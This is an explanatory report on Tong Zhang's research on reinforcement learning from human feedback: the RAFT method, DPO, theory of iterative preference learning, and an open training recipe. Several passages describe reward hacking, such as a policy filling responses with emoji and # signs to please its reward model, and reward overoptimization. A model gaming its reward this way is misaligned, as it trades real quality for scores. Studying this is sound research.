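# Tong Zhang's research on reinforcement learning from human feedback

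## How RLHF works, and the RAFT method of 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments scores highly. It is one of the main steps in turning a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Tong Zhang, a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), has worked with students and collaborators since 2023 on simpler ways to do this training and on the theory behind it.

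Zhang studied at Cornell and Stanford, worked at IBM, Yahoo, Baidu and Tencent, and was a professor at Rutgers and then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). *Computer Science welcomes 17 new faculty members* (Adams, 2023) announced in September 2023 that Zhang would join UIUC that December, so the RAFT method dates from Zhang's time at HKUST. Wei Xiong, one of the method's two lead authors, earned a master's degree from HKUST in 2023 and then moved to UIUC for doctoral work with Zhang and Nan Jiang, according to Xiong's home page, *Wei Xiong*.

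### The pipeline of 2022

A pretrained model has learned to predict internet text, which is a different skill from answering questions helpfully. Much later work on closing that gap builds on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation alone tends to give a weaker model than the full procedure. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of RLHF algorithms, attributes part of the difference to exploration, because a model trained with a reward can find good responses that the examples didn't contain.

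Next come comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $a$ and returns a score $r(x,a)$. The link between scores and rankings is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

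$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,a_w)-r(x,a_l))$, where $a_w$ is the response the contractor preferred and $a_l$ is the other one. The labels are noisy, as the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

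The last stage trains the language model itself, now called the policy because it gives each possible response a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$. The goal is a high reward without straying too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which here is the SFT model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference, and $\eta$ sets the price of that divergence. Zhang's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* derive the exact solution:

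$$\pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\eta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\eta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7. With $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. As $\eta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so OpenAI approached the solution by trial and error with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. Another network, the critic, predicts from each partial response how much reward is still to come. Training makes the chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) more likely when the outcome is better than predicted and less likely when it is worse. PPO also clips the update to discourage changing a token's probability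 by a large factor in a single step. As Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics*, PPO typically needs four models in memory at once: the policy and the critic, which are trained at the same time, the reward model, and the reference model for the KL penalty.

Besides preserving variety, the KL penalty helps prevent reward hacking, in which the reward model gives high scores to responses that people rate poorly. The reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy trained to score well will drift towards responses where the fit is wrong.

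### Three steps and no critic

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, kept the reward model and threw out the reinforcement learning algorithm. RAFT stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning, and one round of it goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts (2,048 in the language experiments) and sample K responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
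3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept responses, exactly as in SFT.

The rounds repeat until the reward stops rising. Sampling K responses and returning the best, called best-of-K, is a well-known way to improve a model's output without training it, but it requires generating K responses to every user's question. RAFT does this extra sampling during training instead. It trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-K responses, then samples again from the improved policy.

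Because sampling, scoring and fine-tuning happen one after another, the computer needs to hold only one model at a time, so a machine with enough memory for SFT has enough for RAFT. RAFT uses only the ranking of the scores, so adding a constant to them or stretching their scale doesn't affect it, whereas both affect PPO. The kept responses are also an ordinary dataset that a person can read. In an early run, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon used both throughout its responses. Dong and colleagues noticed that the kept data had become less diverse and filtered such responses out.

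An optional version ranks by a KL-adjusted reward,

$$\tilde r(x,a) = r(x,a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$$

so that a response loses points if the policy has become much more likely than the reference model to give it. The adjustment acts only through the choice among K samples. It puts no direct limit on how far fine-tuning then moves the policy.

Selection can improve a model quickly. Suppose a model gives a good answer to some prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model always ranks good answers above bad ones. The chance that all eight samples are bad is $0.8^8$, about 17%, so best-of-8 selects a good answer about 83% of the time. If fine-tuning made the model match its own best-of-8 results exactly, best-of-8 in the next round would fail less than once in a million tries.

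By the same arithmetic, best-of-8 also reduces variety. The 20% might consist of a favourite answer, which the model gives 15% of the time, and an alternative with a slightly lower score, which it gives 5% of the time. Best-of-8 then returns the alternative only when all eight samples miss the favourite and at least one is the alternative. That has probability $0.85^8-0.8^8$, about 10%, while the favourite's share rises to 73%, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 7 to 1. After one more perfect round, the alternative has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, even if people would have liked it just as well. Dong and colleagues' formula for the ideal solution likewise puts probability 1 on the single best response, which is the $\eta \to 0$ limit of the KL-penalised solution above.

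Real fine-tuning moves far less per round than this, and runs with K = 8 took 15 to 18 rounds to settle. To justify many rounds at modest K over one round at enormous K, Dong and colleagues give a bound on what best-of-K can gain. For rewards in a range of width $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le K} r(x,a_i)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] + B\sqrt{\tfrac12\log K}$$

Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the work but raises the last term of the bound by only 29%. However, at K = 8 the last term already exceeds $B$, the whole width of the range, so the inequality holds trivially for every K they tried, and the case for diminishing returns has to rest on the measurements.

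### The LLaMA-7B experiment

The main test used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of 112,000 training comparisons about helpful and harmless dialogue. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model that picked the preferred response about 75% of the time. They then ran both RAFT and PPO from the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. They report the mean reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out preferred responses.

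| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, η = 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, η = 0.05 | about 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

The RAFT rows use a sampling temperature of 1.0; a higher temperature makes the samples more varied. The preferred responses in the dataset scored 1.873, so both methods improved on the data they started from, at least as measured by the reward model. RAFT at K = 32 scored 0.217 higher than the main PPO run (η = 0.1). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with that advantage has about a 55% chance of being preferred over the other response. RAFT's gain of 1.52 points over SFT corresponds to a chance of about 82%.

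Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4 and seven people compare responses to 100 random prompts. Against PPO with η = 0.1, RAFT won 65 comparisons and lost 32 when GPT-4 judged, and won 66 and lost 14 when the people judged. The rest were ties. RAFT also trained faster, taking 5 hours at K = 8 and about 7 at K = 32, compared with about 8.7 for the fastest PPO setting.

Reward rose with the number of samples, K. At temperature 0.85 the final reward was 2.180 for K = 8, 2.251 for K = 16 and 2.329 for K = 32, so each doubling added 0.07 or 0.08. Temperature had a smaller effect on reward. With K = 8, the reward fell from 2.198 at temperature 0.7 to 2.143 at 1.0. The KL-adjusted ranking kept the policy closer to its starting point but reduced the reward from 2.143 to 2.029 at η = 0.1.

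Temperature had a clearer effect on variety. The share of distinct word pairs in the test responses was 0.250 for the SFT model. After RAFT with K = 8, it fell to 0.230 at temperature 0.7 and rose to 0.263 at 1.0. The rise doesn't rule out the narrowing seen in the worked example, because the measure pools responses to thousands of different prompts. A model can use a wider vocabulary overall while giving only one kind of answer to each question.

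RAFT also works on image-generating models, for which PPO is poorly suited. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had lost much of its ability to generate images at a resolution of 256 × 256. RAFT raised the mean aesthetic score of its images, as measured by an automatic scoring model, from 4.63 to 6.14 on the training prompts. This took 8.4 minutes on one graphics card, while DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for image-generating models, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores.

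### How far the win over PPO holds

In the two language runs, RAFT updated every weight in the model. PPO ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte cards, so Dong and colleagues trained it with low-rank adapters, small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. The comparison fairly demonstrates RAFT's practical advantage, since a lab with that hardware would face the same choice, but it is poor evidence that RAFT is the better algorithm when memory is not a constraint.

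The scoring is also a problem, because the reward model that chose RAFT's training data, and that PPO was optimizing, also produced the mean rewards in the table. A policy that had learned to exploit that model would still score well. Dong and colleagues showed how this can happen in a separate test, where they trained against smaller reward models and used the 3-billion-parameter one as a stand-in for the true reward. Under both RAFT and PPO, the larger model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing or levelled off. With the smallest reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO on the larger model's score and then dropped a long way.

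In the comparisons by people, RAFT's margin was much smaller over the PPO run with η = 0.05 than over the other. Against that run, RAFT had 44 wins, 32 losses and 24 ties. Setting ties aside, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. GPT-4, by contrast, gave RAFT a slightly bigger margin over this run (69 to 28) than over the other. RAFT's responses were also about a fifth longer than those of either PPO run, and judges often favour longer responses, although GPT-4 was instructed not to.

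An outside replication supports RAFT's effectiveness but is weaker evidence that RAFT beats PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues, mostly at the company Cohere, used the same dataset and LLaMA-7B and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. RAFT with four samples won 63.3% of the time and PPO 32.0%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, won 61.9%. But PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against RAFT's 62.4, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified the settings PPO depends on and found that, with those settings, PPO surpassed the other methods in every case they tested. So RAFT beat PPO as two teams ran it, but a well-tuned PPO may be much harder to beat.

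Ahmadian and colleagues' more informative comparison was between RAFT and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO samples several responses to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the average of the others, and learns from all of them, without a critic. Its win rate on the same test was 64.1%, barely ahead of RAFT's. With only two samples per prompt, the gap widened to 62.2% for RLOO and 58.4% for RAFT. RAFT discards everything except the top response, so it wastes information and depends heavily on the top rank being right. When Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the rewards, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO did. Dong and colleagues had found RAFT steadier under noise than PPO. The two results are compatible, because noise in the rewards also distorts PPO's critic, and RLOO has none.

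### Relatives of RAFT, and Meta's use of the idea

Most of RAFT's components were not new. Best-of-K was already used to choose outputs, and expert iteration, an older idea in reinforcement learning, alternates between finding better actions by search and training a policy to imitate them. RAFT can be seen as expert iteration with best-of-K as the search. A similar method, RRHF, appeared at about the same time. Dong and colleagues say the two differ in where they get responses, with RRHF drawing on a range of sources and RAFT sampling mainly from the model being trained. Ahmadian and colleagues group RAFT with ReST, a method from later in 2023 that also fine-tunes repeatedly on a subset of responses that a reward model selects.

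The largest early trial of the idea was at Meta. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of the company's chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only "rejection sampling fine-tuning", which is the same loop as RAFT. After that, it also ran PPO on the resulting model. The trial showed that the loop could be used for most of the RLHF of a 70-billion-parameter model. It isn't evidence that Meta took the method from RAFT, since *Llama 2* credits earlier work for both the selection of responses and the training on them. Meta sampled only from the largest model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its responses. Dong and colleagues had tried the same on a small scale, where a 2.7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of 0.739 when trained on LLaMA-7B's samples and 0.210 when trained on its own.

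Improvements in average reward can hide losses in specific skills. Meta's third version, which learned only from samples of the second, became worse at writing rhymes even as its overall performance improved. Meta reports that adding the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows that the company was still using the technique, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keeping the best for fine-tuning. Zhang's group also returned to RAFT, for mathematical reasoning.

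In the RAFT experiments, Dong and colleagues trained the reward model once, before the first round, and did not update it as the policy changed. Meta instead kept collecting human comparisons of its newest models' responses and retraining the reward model on them, so that its scores would stay accurate as the policy's responses changed.

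## Why collect new preferences during training: the theory from late 2023

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, by Xiong, Dong and colleagues, analyzes how a fixed set of comparisons, like the one behind RAFT's reward model, limits training and what new comparisons can add. The paper first appeared in December 2023, and Zhang is its last author.

During training, the policy can move far from the model whose responses were compared. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which PPO took the policy to a KL divergence above 25 from its starting point. At 25, a typical response from the new policy is about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, times as likely under that policy as under the old one. Comparisons between the old model's responses may include almost no responses like those the new policy produces.

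Xiong and colleagues distinguish three settings by when people give their judgments. In offline learning, developers use a fixed set of comparisons. In online learning, they collect new preferences on the model's responses during training. Hybrid learning starts from an existing set and adds to it, as Meta did for Llama 2 with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. By this definition, RAFT is an offline method, and so is PPO with a fixed reward model. Both generate new responses throughout training, but a model fitted to the old comparisons scores them, so people give no new judgments.

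### The optimal policy and DPO

The analysis treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, a problem in which each round consists of a prompt, a response and some feedback, and nothing carries over to the next round. The objective is the KL-penalised reward from before, with the solution $\pi^*(a\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\eta}/Z(x)$. To see why this is optimal, take a single prompt and move the reward inside the logarithm:

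$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(x,a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right] = \eta\log Z(x)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

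If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy at η = 1 gives the better one with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. At η = 0.1 the probability is above 99.99%. Earlier theory of RLHF had mostly left out the penalty, and without it the optimal policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023, uses the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

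$$r(x,a)=\eta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\eta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting this into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid x)}\right)$$

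The policy therefore also serves as a reward model. In the example, a policy that splits 73 to 27 implies a reward gap of 1 if η = 1 and 0.1 if η = 0.1.

DPO depends heavily on which responses the comparisons include. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data compare only A with B. Even with infinitely many labels, the loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's, so C can have any share of the total without changing the loss. Xiong and colleagues show that DPO is guaranteed to reach $\pi^*$ only if the data cover every response that $\pi^*$ could give, which no fixed dataset comes close to doing for a language model.

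### Pessimism, for when there are no new labels

To measure how much a dataset leaves unknown, Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,a)=\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response, with length at most 1, and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights, with length at most $B$. A comparison tells us only about the direction in which the two responses' features differ. The matrix

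$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{(x,a_1,a_2)}\big(\phi(x,a_1)-\phi(x,a_2)\big)\big(\phi(x,a_1)-\phi(x,a_2)\big)^\top$$

adds up these directions, with λ a small constant, and the uncertainty about a new feature difference $z$ is $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. If $n$ past comparisons pointed along $z$ and the rest at right angles to it, the uncertainty about a $z$ of length 1 is $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. If none pointed that way, it stays at $1/\sqrt\lambda$ however big the dataset is.

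Pessimism means subtracting a multiple of this uncertainty from the estimated reward, enough that the result is very probably below the true reward. The policy then gains little from favouring responses whose high estimated rewards are based on little data. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any other policy whose typical responses the data cover well. In one version of the method, the policy does at least as well as a chosen baseline policy regardless of the data. Another version is easier to use in practice because PPO can use the adjusted reward directly, and in DPO the adjustment becomes an extra term inside σ, the difference between the two responses' uncertainties.

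Pessimism protects against errors, but it can't find a good response of a kind that the data lack.

### The main agent and the enhancer

The online algorithm uses two policies with different jobs. Each round goes as follows:

1. Fit the reward to all the comparisons so far, and take the optimal policy for it as the main agent.
2. Choose an enhancer, a policy whose responses differ from the main agent's where the reward is most uncertain.
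3. For each of $m$ new prompts, sample one response from each policy, ask people which they prefer, and add the answers to the data.

Only the main agent has to be good, so the enhancer can give poor responses as long as the comparisons are informative. But η times the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent can't exceed the uncertainty it explores. In the hybrid version, where the existing data already cover the good responses, the reference model serves as the enhancer and there is no deliberate exploration.

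Theorem 3 of the paper gives the cost of the exploring version. With high probability, at least one round's main agent comes within about ε of the optimal objective after

$$mT=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-B}+e^{B}}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem asks nothing of any earlier dataset. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons, and so does doubling the number of features. The number of possible responses doesn't appear, which Xiong and colleagues take as an argument for training a reward model, since a reward such as politeness can be much simpler than the policy that earns it.

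However, γ shrinks exponentially as $B$ grows, so the factor $1/\gamma^2$ rises from about 26 at $B=1$ to about 22,600 at $B=5$. This happens because preferences saturate. A response with a lead of 5 points wins 99.3% of its comparisons and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes a great many labels to tell those leads apart.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that the number of samples needed can grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the reward range. Their algorithm explores according to the predicted chance of winning a comparison instead of the predicted reward, and it occasionally replaces the policy that supplies the opposing responses with a better one. If the opponent stays weak, the current policy wins nearly every comparison and the labels provide little information about how to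 improve it, which is a reason not to use the reference model as the enhancer.

### What the theorem leaves out

A language model's reward isn't linear in a known list of features, and neural networks have no formula for uncertainty like the one above. With 100 features, the theorem also requires roughly 650 rounds ($T$), whereas the experiments used three.

For the enhancer, Xiong and colleagues therefore use approximations that others had used to get varied responses. Anthropic had paired models from different stages of training, and Meta had also varied the sampling temperature. For their larger run, Xiong and colleagues used best-of-8 sampling from the main agent. This keeps the enhancer close to the main agent, with a KL divergence of at most $\log 8-\tfrac78$, about 1.2. But best-of-8 picks the response with the highest score, not the one whose score is least certain, so Theorem 3 doesn't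 cover it. As Chen and colleagues point out, exploration schemes of this sort require solving an intractable optimization problem, and the published experiments usually test heuristics instead.

### Multi-step rejection sampling

The paper also proposes a method for when new human labels are unavailable. The method builds on RSO (rejection sampling optimization), which trains a reward model on the existing comparisons and uses it to draw samples from $\pi^*$. To do this, RSO samples responses from the reference model and accepts each with probability $e^{-(R-r)/\eta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $R$ is the highest possible reward. The accepted responses follow $\pi^*$, so they suit DPO better than old data from other sources. The reward model then labels pairs of these responses, and DPO trains on the labeled pairs.

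However, few responses pass. If the gap between an average response and the best one is 1 and η = 0.1, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one response in 22,000. With a realistic number of samples, the accepted responses can be a poor approximation of $\pi^*$.

Multi-step RSO reaches the target in stages. It starts with a large η, for which the target is close to the reference model and rejection sampling accepts most samples. It trains the policy towards that target, then samples from the trained policy to reach the target for a smaller η. In the same example, 11 evenly spaced steps would each accept about 40% of samples. The experiments used three steps, with η = 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

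### The experiments

The controlled test used Open-LLaMA-3B and prompts from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. UltraRM-13B, a larger reward model, gave every preference label instead of people. The offline methods had 77,000 labelled pairs from the start. The hybrid method started with 25,000 and got labels for 52,000 new pairs over three rounds of DPO, so the total was the same. It used the starting model as its enhancer.

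Xiong and colleagues scored the results with UltraRM-13B on held-out HH-RLHF prompts and on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset the policies had not trained on. They also used GPT-4 to compare each model with DPO on 100 HH-RLHF prompts, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half.

| Method | Reward, HH-RLHF | Reward, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 score against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
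| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid, three rounds of DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 0.65 |

With the same number of labels, the hybrid method clearly beat offline DPO, with 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties as judged by GPT-4. Xiong and colleagues had strengthened the baseline by using UltraRM-13B itself to pick the best DPO checkpoint. Each round of the hybrid method also achieved higher reward than the one before at the same KL divergence. Length may explain a little of this, because the hybrid method's average response grew from 161 to 263 tokens over the three rounds, but DPO's average was already 241.

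The case for new labels in particular is weaker. Multi-step RSO used no new labels, yet it achieved 85% of the hybrid method's gain in reward over DPO, and its responses were not longer than DPO's. On the UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 scored the two methods almost the same, 0.60 for multi-step RSO and 0.59 for the hybrid. Most of the improvement in this test seems to come from training on the model's own responses, regardless of who or what labels them. Xiong and colleagues still rank multi-step RSO second to collecting new feedback, because a learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point.

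The larger run started from Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used UltraFeedback prompts, labels from UltraRM-13B and best-of-8 as the enhancer. The model was tested on AlpacaEval 2, where a preview version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. After three rounds it won 30.49% of the time, or 24.17% after correcting for answer length. It had passed both offline DPO and RAFT by the second round. The paper's introduction reports a length-controlled figure of 34.79%, from a later version that used a stronger reward model, heavily filtered prompts and extra prompts written by GPT-4. The gain of more than 10 points is due to those changes rather than the algorithm.

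### Faster learning because of the KL penalty

The $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Theorem 3 is no better than the usual rate for a bandit without a KL penalty, because the proof makes little use of the penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024, with Zhang again the last author) uses the penalty to get $1/\varepsilon$. That paper and the later ones below write the penalty as $\eta^{-1}\mathrm{KL}$, so their η is the inverse of the one used here. All the formulas that follow are converted to this report's η.

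The improvement follows from the exact formula for the shortfall, $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. If the estimated reward is wrong by a small amount Δ, the resulting policy's divergence from $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\Delta^2$, and the shortfall is at most about $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]/\eta$. In the two-response example at η = 1, estimating the reward gap as 1.1 instead of 1 gives a shortfall of about 0.001, and estimating it as 1.05 gives a quarter of that. Since squared errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ samples, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ samples. Without the penalty, the policy always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward. If that choice is wrong, the shortfall can be as large as the error itself, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

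For preference labels, the full bound is of the order

$$e^{B}\log N\left(\frac{D^2}{\eta^2}+\frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $N$ measures the number of candidate reward functions, $B$ now bounds the reward, and $D$ measures how poorly the reference model's responses cover the rest. Poor coverage adds a fixed cost here, where earlier results had multiplied the whole bill by it. Zhao and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can do with fewer than about $\log N$ times the smaller of $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$. The fast rate therefore applies only once ε is below η. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 10,000.

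Their algorithm needs only two rounds of data, one from the reference model and one from an intermediate policy, which is much closer to how developers collect labels. It still needs good coverage from the reference model, and the exponential factor $e^B$ remains.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition. Their algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward, the opposite of pessimism, so that the policy tries responses it knows little about. The regret, meaning the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, is

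$$O\!\left(\frac{d_{\mathcal R}}{\eta}\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d_{\mathcal R}$, the eluder dimension, measures how often new data can still surprise the reward model. The earlier analysis gave regret that grows as $\sqrt T$. Going from one million rounds to four million doubles $\sqrt T$ but raises $\log T$ by only a tenth. The proof is for direct reward scores, not comparisons, though Zhao and colleagues say that known techniques extend it.

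The logarithmic rate no longer holds when η is too small. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the threshold in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* for a simpler problem with no prompts, $A$ possible responses and $T$ rounds. When η falls below about $\sqrt{A/T}$, the best possible regret returns to about $\sqrt{AT}$, as if there were no penalty. With 100 responses and a million rounds, the threshold is about η = 0.01. They also warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalized objective may not be the best for reward alone.

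Later results cast doubt on whether the enhancer needs to explore at all. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtained logarithmic regret without an exploration bonus by sampling one response from the current best policy and the other from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never changes a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\eta}$ relative to the reference model, so ordinary sampling eventually produces the responses that the optimal policy favors. However, this factor, about 22,000 at η = 0.1, also multiplies their main bound. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the greedy bound and found that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than explicit exploration when the penalty is strong, but a worse one when it is weak.

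At η = 0.1, the exponential factor in Wang and colleagues' greedy bound for direct scores is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which would favour exploration. But this is a worst-case bound, and in Wu and colleagues' simulations greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods. The 3-billion-parameter experiment is consistent with that result, since its hybrid method also paired the main agent with the starting model and used no bonus, but still beat offline DPO.

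## RLHF Workflow: the open recipe of 2024

In early 2024, the best-known examples of RLHF with repeated rounds of new preferences came from Anthropic and Meta. Both companies used PPO, and neither had released all of its data, models and training details. Open projects mostly ran DPO once, on previously collected comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a version of iterative preference learning that outsiders could reproduce. Zhang and Salesforce's Caiming Xiong led the team, which came from Salesforce AI Research and UIUC.

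The team released the models from every stage, the comparison data, the prompts and the code. The project's repository, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), gives step-by-step instructions. Most open projects cannot afford to pay people to compare responses in every round, so a reward model supplied the preferences instead.

### The starting model and the judges

The recipe starts from Llama-3-8B, Meta's pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass over a pool of public instruction datasets, including ShareGPT, SlimOrca, Evol-Instruct, MathInstruct and UltraInteract, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32. Meta had already released a chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the team did the supervised fine-tuning themselves to keep this step open and reproducible.

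Zhang and his coauthors started the reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only version they had early in the project. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, then trained it for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss (learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, batch size 512). The data came from ten public datasets with about 850,000 comparisons. Where a dataset included scores, they dropped pairs whose scores were nearly equal, because those labels tend to be noisy. People had labeled only about a third of the comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 had labeled the rest.

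Dong and colleagues also trained a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses as input and outputs "A" or "B". The predicted chance that the first response is better is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters. The team shuffled the order of the responses in the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to favor whichever came first. A pairwise model doesn't have to score each response separately, so it can represent preferences that no reward function fits, such as preferring response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

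RewardBench, a public test, measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses:

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted only | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| New reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| New pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

UltraRM-13B, which had supplied the labels in the 2023 experiments, did worse on safety and reasoning than a chat model that had not been trained as a judge. The pairwise model was the best at reasoning, which here means math and code, but Dong and colleagues used the reward model for the main run. Ranking eight responses takes eight calls to the reward model, or 28 to the pairwise model if every pair is compared. The reward model's scores are also easier to adjust for length.

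### Three rounds of DPO

The prompts come from six public collections. Each of the three rounds uses 20,000 of them and goes as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, with at most 2,048 tokens each.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Drop the pair if the two are the same.
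3. Add the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and run DPO on all of them for two passes, with η = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 128.

The SFT model is the reference model in every round. Training continues from the latest policy instead of restarting from the SFT model, which halved the training time without hurting the results.

Anyone repeating this has to choose the number of responses per prompt. Dong and colleagues describe the pairs as the best and worst of 8 responses, but they also say that each round generated 16 per prompt. Generating 8 at each temperature would explain both numbers, though the algorithm doesn't specify this. The repository's example commands use 4.

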